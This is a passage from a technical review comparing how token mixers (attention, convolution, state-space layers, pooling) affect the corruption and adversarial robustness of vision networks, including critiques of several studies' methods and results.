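The follow-up did measure corruption robustness for two other networks. ConvFormer mixes tokens with 7 by 7 convolutions in all four stages. CAFormer replaces these with ordinary self-attention in the last two stages. The table shows models trained normally on ImageNet alone.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-A (%) | Sketch (%) |
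| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvFormer-S18 | 27 | 83.0 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 35.2 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 26 | 83.6 | 47.4 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| ConvFormer-S36 | 40 | 84.1 | 47.1 | 33.2 | 38.4 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 39 | 84.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 39.5 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 57 | 84.5 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 56 | 85.2 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 39.6 |
| ConvFormer-B36 | 100 | 84.8 | 46.3 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 | 85.5 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 42.5 |

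At every size, the version with attention has a lower mCE, by 2.4 to 4.3 points. Part of this gap comes from its slightly higher clean accuracy. CAFormer-S36 and ConvFormer-M36 have the same clean accuracy, but CAFormer-S36 has a 1.8-point lower mCE and far fewer parameters. With pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K, CAFormer's mCE is still 1.0 to 1.3 points lower after interpolating between the ConvFormer sizes to match clean accuracy.

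I think this is among the best evidence that attention helps with corruptions, because the two networks differ in little else. They were, however, trained with different optimisers. Yu and colleagues used AdamW for ConvFormer and LAMB for CAFormer, after finding that the attention model did slightly worse with AdamW at their large batch size.

The swap also changes both the reach of the mixer and whether its weights depend on the image. Results at higher resolution suggest that reach matters. A 7 by 7 filter covers at most a quarter of a 14 by 14 grid, but less than a tenth of the 24 by 24 grid produced by 384 by 384 images. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on images of that size, clean accuracy rose for all of them, but mCE got worse for ConvFormer at three of the four model sizes while improving for CAFormer at three. The gap between the two widened to between 4.9 and 6.7 points.

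CAFormer-S18 also matches FAN-S on ImageNet-C (47.4 against 47.7) without FAN's channel attention, which is another reason to doubt that channel attention is essential.

Yu and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks on these networks.

### Attention against one-dimensional convolution

The most direct replacement of attention tested under adversarial attack is in Wang and Ruan's *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem* (2022), which also offers a theory of how a perturbation grows from block to block.

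Each block adds a correction to its input, $x_k = x_{k-1} + F_k(x_{k-1})$. Wang and Ruan treat the blocks as short steps along a smooth curve that starts at the image and obeys $dx/dt = F(x,t)$. Finding such a curve from its starting point is called a Cauchy problem. An adversarial image starts a second curve a distance $\epsilon$ away, and what matters is how far apart the curves end up. Leaving out a term that is negligible for small perturbations, they get

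$$\|\Delta x(T)\| \le \epsilon\, \exp\left(\int_{t_0}^{T} \sigma_{\max}(t)\,dt\right)$$

$\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a block's correction can stretch a small change in its input. Because the residual connection adds the input back to the correction, a block with factor $\sigma$ can enlarge a perturbation to at most $1 + \sigma$ times its size, and these $1 + \sigma$ limits multiply across blocks. In their smallest networks, the average $\sigma_{\max}$ was 10.45 for a four-block ViT and 9.25 for a convolutional version. Four blocks with these averages could enlarge a perturbation up to about 17,000 times in the ViT and 11,000 times in the convolutional version.

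Wang and Ruan conclude from this bound that the network with the smaller factors is more robust. (Their printed inequality is reversed, apparently by mistake.) But an upper bound doesn't show how much a real perturbation grows, and this one leaves out how far the image was from being misclassified before the perturbation.

In two comparisons, the network with the lower factor was less accurate under PGD, not more. A one-head ViT had an average factor of 10.45 and an accuracy of 39.7%, while a four-head ViT had an average factor of 18.18 and an accuracy of 40.7%. An eight-block ViT had a factor of 7.17 and was five points less accurate than a four-block convolutional network with a factor of 9.25.

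Wang and Ruan built CoViT, a vision transformer that replaces self-attention with one-dimensional convolutions, which slide along the sequence of tokens. They trained CoViTs and standard vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels, using sharpness-aware minimisation and no adversarial training. Within each size group, the table pairs the networks with the same patch size and the closest clean accuracy.

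| Size | Token mixer | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD, per-pixel limit (%) | PGD, Euclidean limit (%) | C&W (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | attention | 73.9 | 27.3 | 16.2 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Small | convolution | 73.7 | 24.4 | 16.3 | 32.8 | 14.3 |
| Medium | attention | 87.7 | 41.5 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 4.9 |
| Medium | convolution | 87.5 | 35.7 | 20.8 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
| Medium, 32-pixel patches | attention | 85.3 | 47.8 | 35.6 | 51.9 | 10.3 |
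| Medium, 32-pixel patches | convolution | 86.1 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 48.0 | 15.2 |
| Large, 32-pixel patches | attention | 84.8 | 46.1 | 34.7 | 49.9 | 9.4 |
| Large, 32-pixel patches | convolution | 85.3 | 46.6 | 35.7 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

FGSM and the per-pixel PGD allow changes of 2/255 (printed as 2/225), and both versions of PGD take seven steps. Under FGSM and PGD, attention is clearly better at medium size and convolution is slightly better at large size. Under C&W, convolution is better in every pair, though by only 0.2 points in the last.

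Wang and Ruan conclude that attention improves robustness to weak attacks only in larger models and reduces robustness to strong attacks. Their abstract gives PGD as an example of a strong attack, but in discussing these results they class seven-step PGD as weak and C&W as strong. Convolution did do better against 20-step PGD in the tiny networks, where the convolutional versions kept 58% to 60% of their clean accuracy and the ViTs kept 48% to 56%.

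I don't think the results show that attention fails once the attack gets stronger. C&W differs from PGD in more than strength, because it has no fixed radius. It balances the length of the perturbation against the chance of changing the label, so the attack can fail because 100 steps weren't enough or because the penalty on length outweighed the gain. Wang and Ruan set a threshold of 260 for a successful attack, without a unit. If that is a Euclidean length with pixel values from 0 to 1, it is no real limit, since the largest possible distance between two such images is 388. The Euclidean PGD had a limit of 2, which its seven steps of 0.2 can't reach from the original image. AutoAttack at one fixed radius would have been a much better test of their claim.

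Networks with the same embedding size were trained on the same data, with the same optimiser and number of epochs, and the clean accuracies in the table are within a point of each other. The networks are therefore much more closely matched than in most comparisons of published models. However, parameter counts are only roughly equal within each size group, and each result seems to come from a single training run.

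Wang and Ruan's CoViT and ViTs also differ in pooling. A class token in CoViT would mix only with its neighbours in the sequence, so CoViT uses average pooling, while the ViTs keep the class token. In DeiT-Ti, replacing the class token with average pooling was enough to nearly double accuracy under PGD. If average pooling also helped CoViT, attention's lead at medium size is an underestimate, and convolution's lead under C&W may be partly due to pooling.

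The convolution is also an odd choice for images because it runs along the sequence of patches. With 16-pixel patches, the patch directly above another is 14 places away in the sequence. The tiny networks used filters three tokens wide, which reach one place further with each block, so after eight blocks a patch still hasn't received any information from the one above it. These networks still beat the ViTs. Global mixing evidently doesn't help a tiny network much on CIFAR-10, but this result is only weak evidence about ImageNet.

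Patch size mattered more than the mixer. Among medium-sized networks, those with 32-pixel patches were about nine points more accurate under per-pixel PGD than those with smaller patches, whether they used attention or convolution. The difference between attention and convolution was five or six points. Other settings may have changed along with patch size, but the result fits the suspicion that large patches account for some of MLP-Mixer's robustness.

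### How a state-space layer mixes tokens

A state-space layer reads the tokens one after another and keeps a running summary of them, called the state $h$:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$\bar A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives, $\bar B_t$ how the new token enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In older state-space models these were the same for every input. Mamba, a design from 2023, computes $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the tokens, and sets $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is learned once and stays fixed. Writing out the recursion gives

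$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t\, \bar A_t \bar A_{t-1} \cdots \bar A_{s+1}\, \bar B_s\, x_s$$

The terms multiplying $x_s$ form a mixing weight. $C_t$ acts roughly like a query and $\bar B_s$ like a key, so the weight depends on the image, as in attention. But the weight also shrinks with each step between the two tokens. If $\bar A$ is 0.9 at each step, a token's weight falls to 35% of its initial value after ten steps and to 0.5% after fifty. The weights don't have to sum to one, because there is no softmax, and computation grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically.

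In a single scan of a state-space layer, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. VMamba, the most studied state-space model for images, therefore scans the grid along four paths and combines the results, so each token can receive information from the whole image. Its four-stage layout is like Swin's.

### VMamba under attack

Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, attacked normally trained models with FGSM and five-step PGD at 1/255, the same settings as in the RVT study. For VMamba they also ran PGD with the gradient through $\Delta$ switched off. The last column is the error rate on ImageNet-C. They label it mCE, but it looks like a plain average, since DeiT-S scores 41.2 and its mCE is usually about 55.

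| Model | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | PGD ignoring $\Delta$ (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 40.5 | 16.4 | – | 41.2 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.8 | 7.3 | – | 45.9 |
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 48.6 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 40.0 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 45.9 | 18.3 | – | 41.0 |
| VMamba-S | 83.5 | 53.4 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 46.3 | 21.6 | – | 36.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 49.8 | 21.6 | – | 40.2 |
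| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 53.9 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 35.7 |

On the PGD column alone, VMamba is remarkably robust. VMamba-T beats Swin-T by 21 points and is even slightly ahead of RVT-S (26.2%).

The next column makes that hard to believe, because the attacker does better against VMamba-S and VMamba-B, by 6.7 and 10.6 points, when it ignores part of the gradient. Discarding that information should make the attack weaker. So the ordinary PGD scores were too high, and VMamba-B's lead over Swin-B shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.6. Du and colleagues interpret this as a defensive effect of $\Delta$, but I think it is a sign of uninformative gradients. Swin's scores are probably too high as well, given how badly it did under AutoAttack in the tests by Shao and colleagues, so the true gap is unknown.

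Du and colleagues make a related mistake about $A$. Because $A$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient the attacker needs never passes through it. That is why switching off $A$'s own gradient left every score unchanged, but they conclude that PGD has trouble estimating that gradient.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger perturbation radius of 8/255. Under FGSM, VMamba-T kept 42.9% accuracy, compared with 36.4% for ConvNeXt-T and 28.9% for Swin-T, but at base size Swin kept 54.8% and VMamba 51.2%. Almost every model fell to nearly zero under 20-step PGD, so the FGSM ranking is weak evidence.

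Their frequency test is more informative. The ViTs held up worst against low-frequency perturbations and best against high-frequency ones, consistent with Shao and colleagues' findings. VMamba, Swin and ConvNeXt all kept over 90% accuracy against low-frequency perturbations as large as 16/255. These three models use different token mixers but share a staged layout, so the layout may matter more than the mixer here.

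Patch attacks give different results. Du and colleagues used Patch-Fool to alter one randomly chosen patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Accuracy fell to 6.6% for DeiT-S, 40.3% for Swin-T and 50.7% for VMamba-T. With four patches altered, it fell to 0.0%, 2.2% and 11.5%. DeiT-S, which uses global softmax attention, did worst, as one would expect if a single patch can capture the attention of all the others. In Swin, a patch can at first capture attention only within its own window. VMamba has global reach and weights that depend on the image, but a patch's influence fades along the scan and doesn't take weight away from other patches. That might explain VMamba's higher accuracy, although nobody seems to have tested it.

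### VMamba on corrupted and incomplete images

VMamba's error on ImageNet-C is 4.5 to 6 points lower than Swin's at every size in the table. But VMamba and DeiT retain nearly the same share of their clean accuracy: 73.0% for VMamba-T and 73.7% for DeiT-S, and 77.3% and 77.4% respectively at base size. Papers on new architectures often use Swin as the transformer baseline, which is easy to beat on corruptions.

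The comparison with convolution favours VMamba a little more. Malik and colleagues measured mCE relative to ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet (two column headings in their results seem to be swapped). VMamba-B and ConvNeXt-B both have 83.8% clean accuracy, but VMamba-B's mCE is about three points lower (53.8 against 56.9). MambaVision-B, a hybrid of Mamba and attention, has an even lower mCE of 49.6, with 84.0% clean accuracy. At tiny size, however, the hybrid is slightly worse than VMamba.

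VMamba and ConvNeXt, which replace attention with other token mixers, lose more accuracy than Swin when patches are missing. Malik and colleagues blanked out about half the patches in images that all three models classified about 97% correctly when intact. Swin-T kept 91.1% accuracy, VMamba-T 86.5% and ConvNeXt-T 70.1%. Du and colleagues also found that Swin did far better than VMamba when they removed whole patches, but VMamba did better when they removed the same number of pixels scattered over the image. They suggest that a blank patch interrupts VMamba's scan, so every later state depends on an incomplete summary of the earlier patches.

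More recent comparisons are scarce. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares self-attention, Mamba and linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less compute. Self-attention classified images best, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. The paper reports that Mamba remains competitive on altered and unusual images, such as those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It also reports that networks generalise better to these images when their mixing matrices have higher rank, meaning more independent patterns of mixing. Self-attention has the highest rank of the three. Clean accuracy follows the same order, however, so rank may not be the reason for the better generalisation. The tests also don't include ImageNet-C or adversarial attacks.

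### The mixers side by side

A Fourier transform can also mix tokens. Each output is then a sum over all tokens, with fixed weights given by sines and cosines. The PoolFormer paper cites one such network that kept about 97% of a standard transformer's accuracy.

The table covers normally trained networks. "Global" and "local" refer to a single layer.

| Token mixer | Reach | Mixing weights | On corruptions | Under small attacks |
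| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | global | input-dependent | slightly better than convolution in the same block; better than an MLP at similar clean accuracy | ViT-B keeps 39.8% under AutoAttack at 0.001, but DeiT-B only 20.4% |
| Window attention (Swin) | local | input-dependent | worse than DeiT, ConvNeXt and VMamba | Swin-S keeps 7.9% under the same attack |
| MLP across positions | global | fixed | about as good as a ResNet of equal clean accuracy | Mixer-B keeps 34.5% under the same attack |
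| Convolution | local | fixed | slightly worse than attention in the same block | mixed results against attention on CIFAR-10 |
| State-space layer (VMamba) | global, over four scans | input-dependent | better than Swin, about level with DeiT | ahead of Swin under PGD, with unreliable gradients; AutoAttack untested |
| Average pooling (PoolFormer) | local | fixed | untested | untested |
| Random matrix | global | fixed | untested | untested |
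| Fourier transform | global | fixed | not checked | not checked |

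## Do the findings hold after adversarial training?

Almost all comparisons of token mixers under attack use normally trained networks, usually at a radius of 1/255 or less. Their rankings may not hold for adversarially trained ImageNet models, which researchers usually test at 4/255. Normally trained networks lose practically all their accuracy at that radius.

Adversarial training also changes which features a network learns. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) computed perturbations against several networks, stretched them to the full range of pixel values, and showed them to other classifiers without the photographs. When the perturbations came from a normally trained network, a large ConvNeXt ranked the photograph's true class in its top five guesses 0.8% of the time, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. The rate was 38.4% when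 they came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 43.9% when they came from an adversarially trained XCiT-S12, a transformer variant. An attacker evidently has to alter recognisable shapes to fool these adversarially trained networks.

Adversarial training also changes attention. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, plotted where the class token attends in the last block of DeiT-S. After normal training, the heads' attention maps are mostly sparse and similar to one another. After adversarial training, the heads attend to the objects in the picture, with different heads attending to different parts. These maps resemble those from DINO, a training method that uses no labels. However, the evidence for these changes is a handful of example images.

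Early results on CIFAR-10 suggested that robustness rankings might change after adversarial training. Shao and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-Base with 4-pixel patches, a wide ResNet and a small ResNet for 20 epochs each, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 47.6% for the ViT, 48.4% for the wide ResNet and 44.4% for the small ResNet. The ViT was more accurate than the wide ResNet on clean images (85.9% against 80.3%), but it no longer had its usual advantage under attack.

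They suspected that the ViT needed more data or longer training. Mo, Wu and colleagues later found in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) that ordinary pre-training on ImageNet raises a ViT's robust accuracy by about 16 points, while doubling the adversarial training from 40 to 80 epochs doesn't help. The ViT in the CIFAR-10 comparison was already pre-trained, so a lack of pre-training can't explain the result.

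### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt in steps

Croce and Hein turned a ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T through a series of changes. None of the versions contains self-attention, so any improvement must come from something else. They trained each version normally, then adversarially at 4/255 for 16 epochs with a one-step attack, and tested it on 1,000 images with the two self-tuning PGD attacks from AutoAttack.

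The patch stem in the table replaces ResNet's first layers with a convolution over non-overlapping patches, much like a ViT's patch embedding. GELU is a smooth activation function that replaces ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The last column shows results for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2, which the networks weren't trained on.

| Network | Clean (%) | 4/255 per pixel (%) | Euclidean length 2 (%) |
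| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With wider, depth-wise convolution | 63.0 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| With patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| With patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| With all three | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

On its own, the patch stem makes no real difference to robustness against the attack used in training, and GELU adds 1.5 points. Together they add 5.3 points. In RVT, however, the gains from separate changes shrank when Mao and colleagues combined them, so testing parts one at a time can understate or overstate their combined effect.

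The patch stem more than doubles accuracy under the Euclidean attack. The results in this column are noisy, as one later step towards ConvNeXt lowers accuracy by ten points and the next restores eight. But every version with a patch stem scores at least 28.9%, and every version without one scores at most 19.6%. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it does not require attention layers.

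Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation, another difference between CNNs and ViTs, raised accuracy at 4/255 by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by two points. Most of the other late steps raised or lowered accuracy by about as much.

Croce and Hein repeated the main comparison with 100 epochs of training. ResNet-50 with GELU kept 36.7% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. Adding the patch stem and depth-wise convolution raised this to 44.0%, and ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. Those two changes therefore account for over three quarters of ConvNeXt-T's lead. The modified ResNet may have had a slight advantage, because its training attacks took up to three steps, compared with two for the plain ResNet.

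### Attacks that the training left out

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may still fail against another. Croce and Hein took networks trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel and tested them against five other attacks. One limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 2, and another limits the sum of all its changes to 75. The other three can change 100 pixels, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, or a frame two pixels wide by any amount. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with full AutoAttack results in the first three columns.

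| Network | 4/255 per pixel | Euclidean length 2 | Sum of 75 | 100 pixels | Patch | Frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 36.7 | 18.9 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| The same with patch stem and depth-wise convolution | 44.0 | 34.2 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-S | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
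| XCiT-S12 | 41.7 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |

Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of 6.1 and a sum of 2,361. The limits of 2 on the length and 75 on the sum are much tighter overall, but they let the attacker concentrate the change on a few values. The other three attacks concentrate it even more.

DeiT-S is the weakest of these networks under the attack used in training, but among the strongest under every concentrated attack. The patch stem and depth-wise convolution close nearly three quarters of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under the Euclidean limit, but only a little over 40% of it in the next two columns. The rest may be due to attention, or to DeiT's larger patches, unchanging grid or training. Training is a possible cause because the DeiT-S weights came from an earlier study with heavier data augmentation.

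Why would a patch stem help against a kind of attack that the training left out? Croce and Hein conjecture that it reduces the number of dimensions, which makes the two ways of measuring a perturbation more alike. For a perturbation $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|x\|_\infty$$

so the two lengths can differ by a factor of up to 388 over a whole image but by less than 7 within a 4 by 4 colour patch.

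This explanation of the stem is doubtful. ConvNeXt-T's usual stem turns the 48 numbers in each patch into 96, which isn't a reduction. XCiT also makes its tokens with a series of small convolutions, and it does best of all under the Euclidean limit. The old stem may have been the problem. ResNet's first layers include max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so a large change to a few pixels can displace the values around them. The patch stem both removes max pooling and separates the patches, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the effects of these two changes.

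The patch column is relevant to the finding that an adversarial patch can capture a ViT's attention. Croce and Hein also attacked normally trained networks, searching over patch positions, including those where the patch straddles four tokens. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for DeiT-S, 1.2% for ResNet-50 and 4.1% for XCiT-S12. In an earlier result, DeiT-B had kept 13.1% accuracy against a patch fixed in one corner, but their attack reduced that to zero too. Much of the apparent difference between normally trained architectures therefore came from weak attacks.

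After adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy under a patch attack and a ResNet-50 from the same earlier study kept 14.5%, although the two are about equally accurate under whole-image perturbations of 4/255. Neither network was trained on patch attacks. Training on small perturbations of the whole image seems to remove part of what makes attention vulnerable to patches.

### Four architectures and two recipes

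Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained four architectures on ImageNet with a perturbation size of 4/255, using two recipes. The usual recipe for ViTs uses heavy data augmentation. Their light recipe uses only crops, flips and colour changes, increases the perturbation size gradually over the first ten epochs, and raises weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tenfold.

| Network | How tokens exchange information | Usual recipe, AutoAttack (%) | Light recipe, AutoAttack (%) | Light recipe, clean (%) |
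| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoolFormer-M12 | average pooling | 34.1 | 34.7 | 66.2 |
| DeiT-S | self-attention | 32.7 | 37.9 | 66.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | mainly convolution | 28.7 | 41.8 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolution | 0.1 (training failed) | 44.4 | 71.6 |

The two recipes rank the architectures in opposite orders. For XCiT-S12, the choice of recipe makes a difference of 13 points, more than the gap between the best and worst architectures under the light recipe. Lighter augmentation accounts for 9.4 of those points. Testing token mixers with only the usual recipe would have favoured pooling and made convolution look untrainable.

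DeiT-S, which uses attention, and PoolFormer, which uses pooling, each have 22 million parameters and almost equal clean accuracy. Under the light recipe, DeiT-S is 3.2 points more robust. Weight decay may account for some of that lead, because PoolFormer failed to train with the higher value and kept the usual one, while XCiT-S12 gained 3.0 points from the higher value. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained and attacked the networks with Euclidean perturbations of length 3 instead, DeiT-S kept 36.2% accuracy and PoolFormer 36.0%. The networks also differ in layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the token mixer. Still, it strongly suggests that an adversarially trained network doesn't need attention to be robust.

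XCiT's success isn't clear evidence for attention between patches. Its main operation, cross-covariance attention, compares channels instead of tokens, like the first version of FAN's channel attention. Each output is a weighted combination of the channels at a single position. The weights depend on the whole image, but the operation doesn't move content from one patch to another. Two depth-wise convolutions in each block do most of the mixing between patches.

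Attention between tokens therefore can't explain XCiT-S12's 3.9-point lead over DeiT-S. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the lead to cross-covariance attention, but the convolutions could explain it equally well, since a depth-wise convolution also gave normally trained DeiT-Ti its largest gain. Training XCiT without its convolutions, or DeiT with them, would separate the two effects.

The evidence for the operation itself came from ImageNet-100, where XCiT-S12 had 54.8% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's attacks, compared with 33.3% for DeiT-S. This is weak evidence that the operation improves robustness, because the order reversed on full ImageNet with the usual recipe, with XCiT-S12 at 28.7% and DeiT-S at 32.7%.

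### Convolution and windows move up the ranking

When Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on normally trained models, ConvNeXt-S trailed DeiT-S by 14 points and Swin-B trailed DeiT-B by 18. Adversarial training puts ConvNeXt ahead of DeiT-S, at least for the slightly smaller ConvNeXt-T, which leads by 6.5 points under the light recipe.

Whether Swin is more robust than ViT after adversarial training depends on the images. Mo and colleagues adversarially trained Swin-B and ViT-B at 8/255 after the same kind of pre-training. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, ViT-B had 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and Swin-B had 46.9%. On Imagenette's ordinary-sized images, Swin-B had 74.6% and ViT-B had 67.0%. They suggest that Swin's layout suits detailed pictures with objects of many sizes and helps little on CIFAR-10.

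Local windows and an early fine grid both looked like weaknesses in normally trained networks, but neither prevents a network from becoming robust through adversarial training. This doesn't show that either feature helps, because none of these studies varied either one alone.

The strongest ImageNet models in these 2022 studies each use a different token mixer. At a perturbation size of 4/255, XCiT-L12 kept 47.6% accuracy and a Swin-B kept 47.4%. ConvNeXt-T, which has far fewer parameters, kept 46.2% on a smaller test set. Newer models have probably overtaken all three.

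### When easier attacks make better training

One reason for the changed rankings may lie in the training attacks. On ImageNet, adversarial training usually takes only one or two attack steps per image, to save computation. If an architecture makes such short attacks fail, it trains on feeble perturbations. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss $L$ after $k$ steps with the loss after 200:

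$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, $d_1$ is −0.1. Values near zero mean that the short attack raises the loss almost as much as the long one.

Throughout training, one-step attacks were more effective against XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T than against ResNet-50, which ended up less robust. They were very ineffective against XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation. Results for the largest model, XCiT-L12, are more direct evidence that the strength of the training attack affects robustness. When XCiT-L12 was trained on one-step attacks, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.8%, lower than that of the medium-sized XCiT. Adding a second step to the training attack raised it to 47.6%.

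So a component that makes gradients less informative can inflate a normally trained network's score under PGD but lower an adversarially trained network's score, because it weakens the examples that network learns from. GELU may help adversarial training for the opposite reason, since smooth functions make short attacks easier to compute.

AutoAttack results are also easier to trust after adversarial training. For XCiT-S12, 2,345 of 5,000 images survived AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, and its other two attacks, one of which uses no gradients, broke only one of those. Plain PGD can still mislead, since the one-step XCiT-L12 beat the medium model under ten-step PGD (52.2% against 51.5%) but lost to it under AutoAttack.

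### Dropping the gradients of attention

Mo and colleagues left the network unchanged and altered how the training attack passes through attention. When the attack computes its gradient, each attention layer $A_i$ counts or drops out at random:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i-1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z'_i}\left(u_i\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial z_{i-1}} + 1\right)$$

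Here $f_i$ is the rest of the block, and $u_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The 1 in the brackets comes from the skip connection. Training starts with $p = 1$ and lowers $p$ to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs, after which the attacks are ordinary PGD.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column gives results for a second method by Mo and colleagues, which erases the perturbation on randomly chosen patches during the same early period and does not modify attention.

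| Network | Ordinary adversarial training (%) | Dropping attention gradients (%) | Erasing the perturbation on patches (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.7 |
| DeiT-S | 47.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| ViT-B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Swin-B | 46.9 | 44.4 | 47.3 |
| ConViT-S | 30.6 | 48.7 | 48.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and Swin-B loses 2.5 points. ConViT-S gains 18, but only because its ordinary training went badly. Erasing patches does at least as well in every row, so the benefit probably comes from weaker attacks at the start and has little to do with attention.

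The formula supports this reading. In a ViT that classifies from its class token, attention is the only route from the patches to that token. Dropping every attention gradient therefore makes the gradient at the image exactly zero, so the attack can't improve on its starting point. The first training attacks are effectively absent, much as when the perturbation size starts at zero in the light recipe. Mo and colleagues also chose the best of four warm-up lengths for each network and method, an advantage that ordinary training didn't have.

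*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a related effect in training with one-step attacks, a method that can suddenly stop protecting a network against attacks with more steps. Setting random self-attention outputs to zero (dropout) made the training more stable. Removing random patches did the same and reduced computation, so here too the benefit isn't specific to attention.

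None of these experiments varied the number of heads, the class token or the positional embedding by itself, so they can neither confirm nor overturn RVT's rankings for those parts.

### Heads that attend to blank regions

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of robustness inside CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They compared the standard model with FARE and TeCoA, two versions adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255.

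One experiment replaced the standard model's layers with FARE's, one after another starting from the input, and attacked each hybrid on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. Replacing only the patch embedding raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention layer raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little. FARE's patch embedding responds more to broad shapes and less to fine detail than the standard one, which fits the finding that high-frequency perturbations cause much of the accuracy loss in many networks under attack.

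In the first attention layer, standard CLIP's class token attends to the outlines and textures of objects, while FARE's attends mostly to white or blank regions, often in the background. Nie and colleagues calculated each head's Shapley value, which averages the change in robustness from adding that head to every possible selection of the others. The heads with the highest values focused on white regions. The few with negative values spread their attention more widely and over more meaningful content.

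In FARE, the layer's output hardly depends on the image. The outputs for two random photographs have an average cosine similarity of 0.985, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. The layer therefore passes on little of the perturbation, but also little of the content. This is nearly the reverse of the theory that attention suppresses noise by grouping the tokens of an object.

Croce and Hein found that attention heads focus on objects after adversarial training, but they saw this in the last block of DeiT-S rather than the first block of CLIP. Both findings can hold for the same network if its early attention ignores fragile detail and its late attention selects among the remaining features.

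Nie and colleagues explain the preference for white by saying that a small perturbation is negligible next to pixel values near 255. That can't be the whole reason, because the patch embedding is linear, so the same perturbation shifts a white patch's token as far as a grey one's. White does help in that an attacker can only darken it, which halves the available range. Normalisation could also help if white patches produce long tokens, because it would shrink the perturbation along with the token.

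The robustness figures call for caution because FARE loses so little accuracy. Averaged over 16 datasets, its accuracy falls only from 56.2% on clean images to 52.8% at 4/255 under one of AutoAttack's four attacks, while DeiT-S with the light recipe loses 29 points on ImageNet at the same radius. A loss as small as FARE's would be normal if the perturbations were generated on standard CLIP and then applied to the other models. In that case, the layer replacements would show only which layers stop a transferred attack, and the Shapley values would have the same limitation. The attention maps and similarity scores don't depend on the strength of the attack.

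The same doubt applies to R-Adapt, the defence that Nie and colleagues built on these findings. It blurs the image slightly and replaces some or all of the first attention layer's output with a fixed matrix $A$:

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

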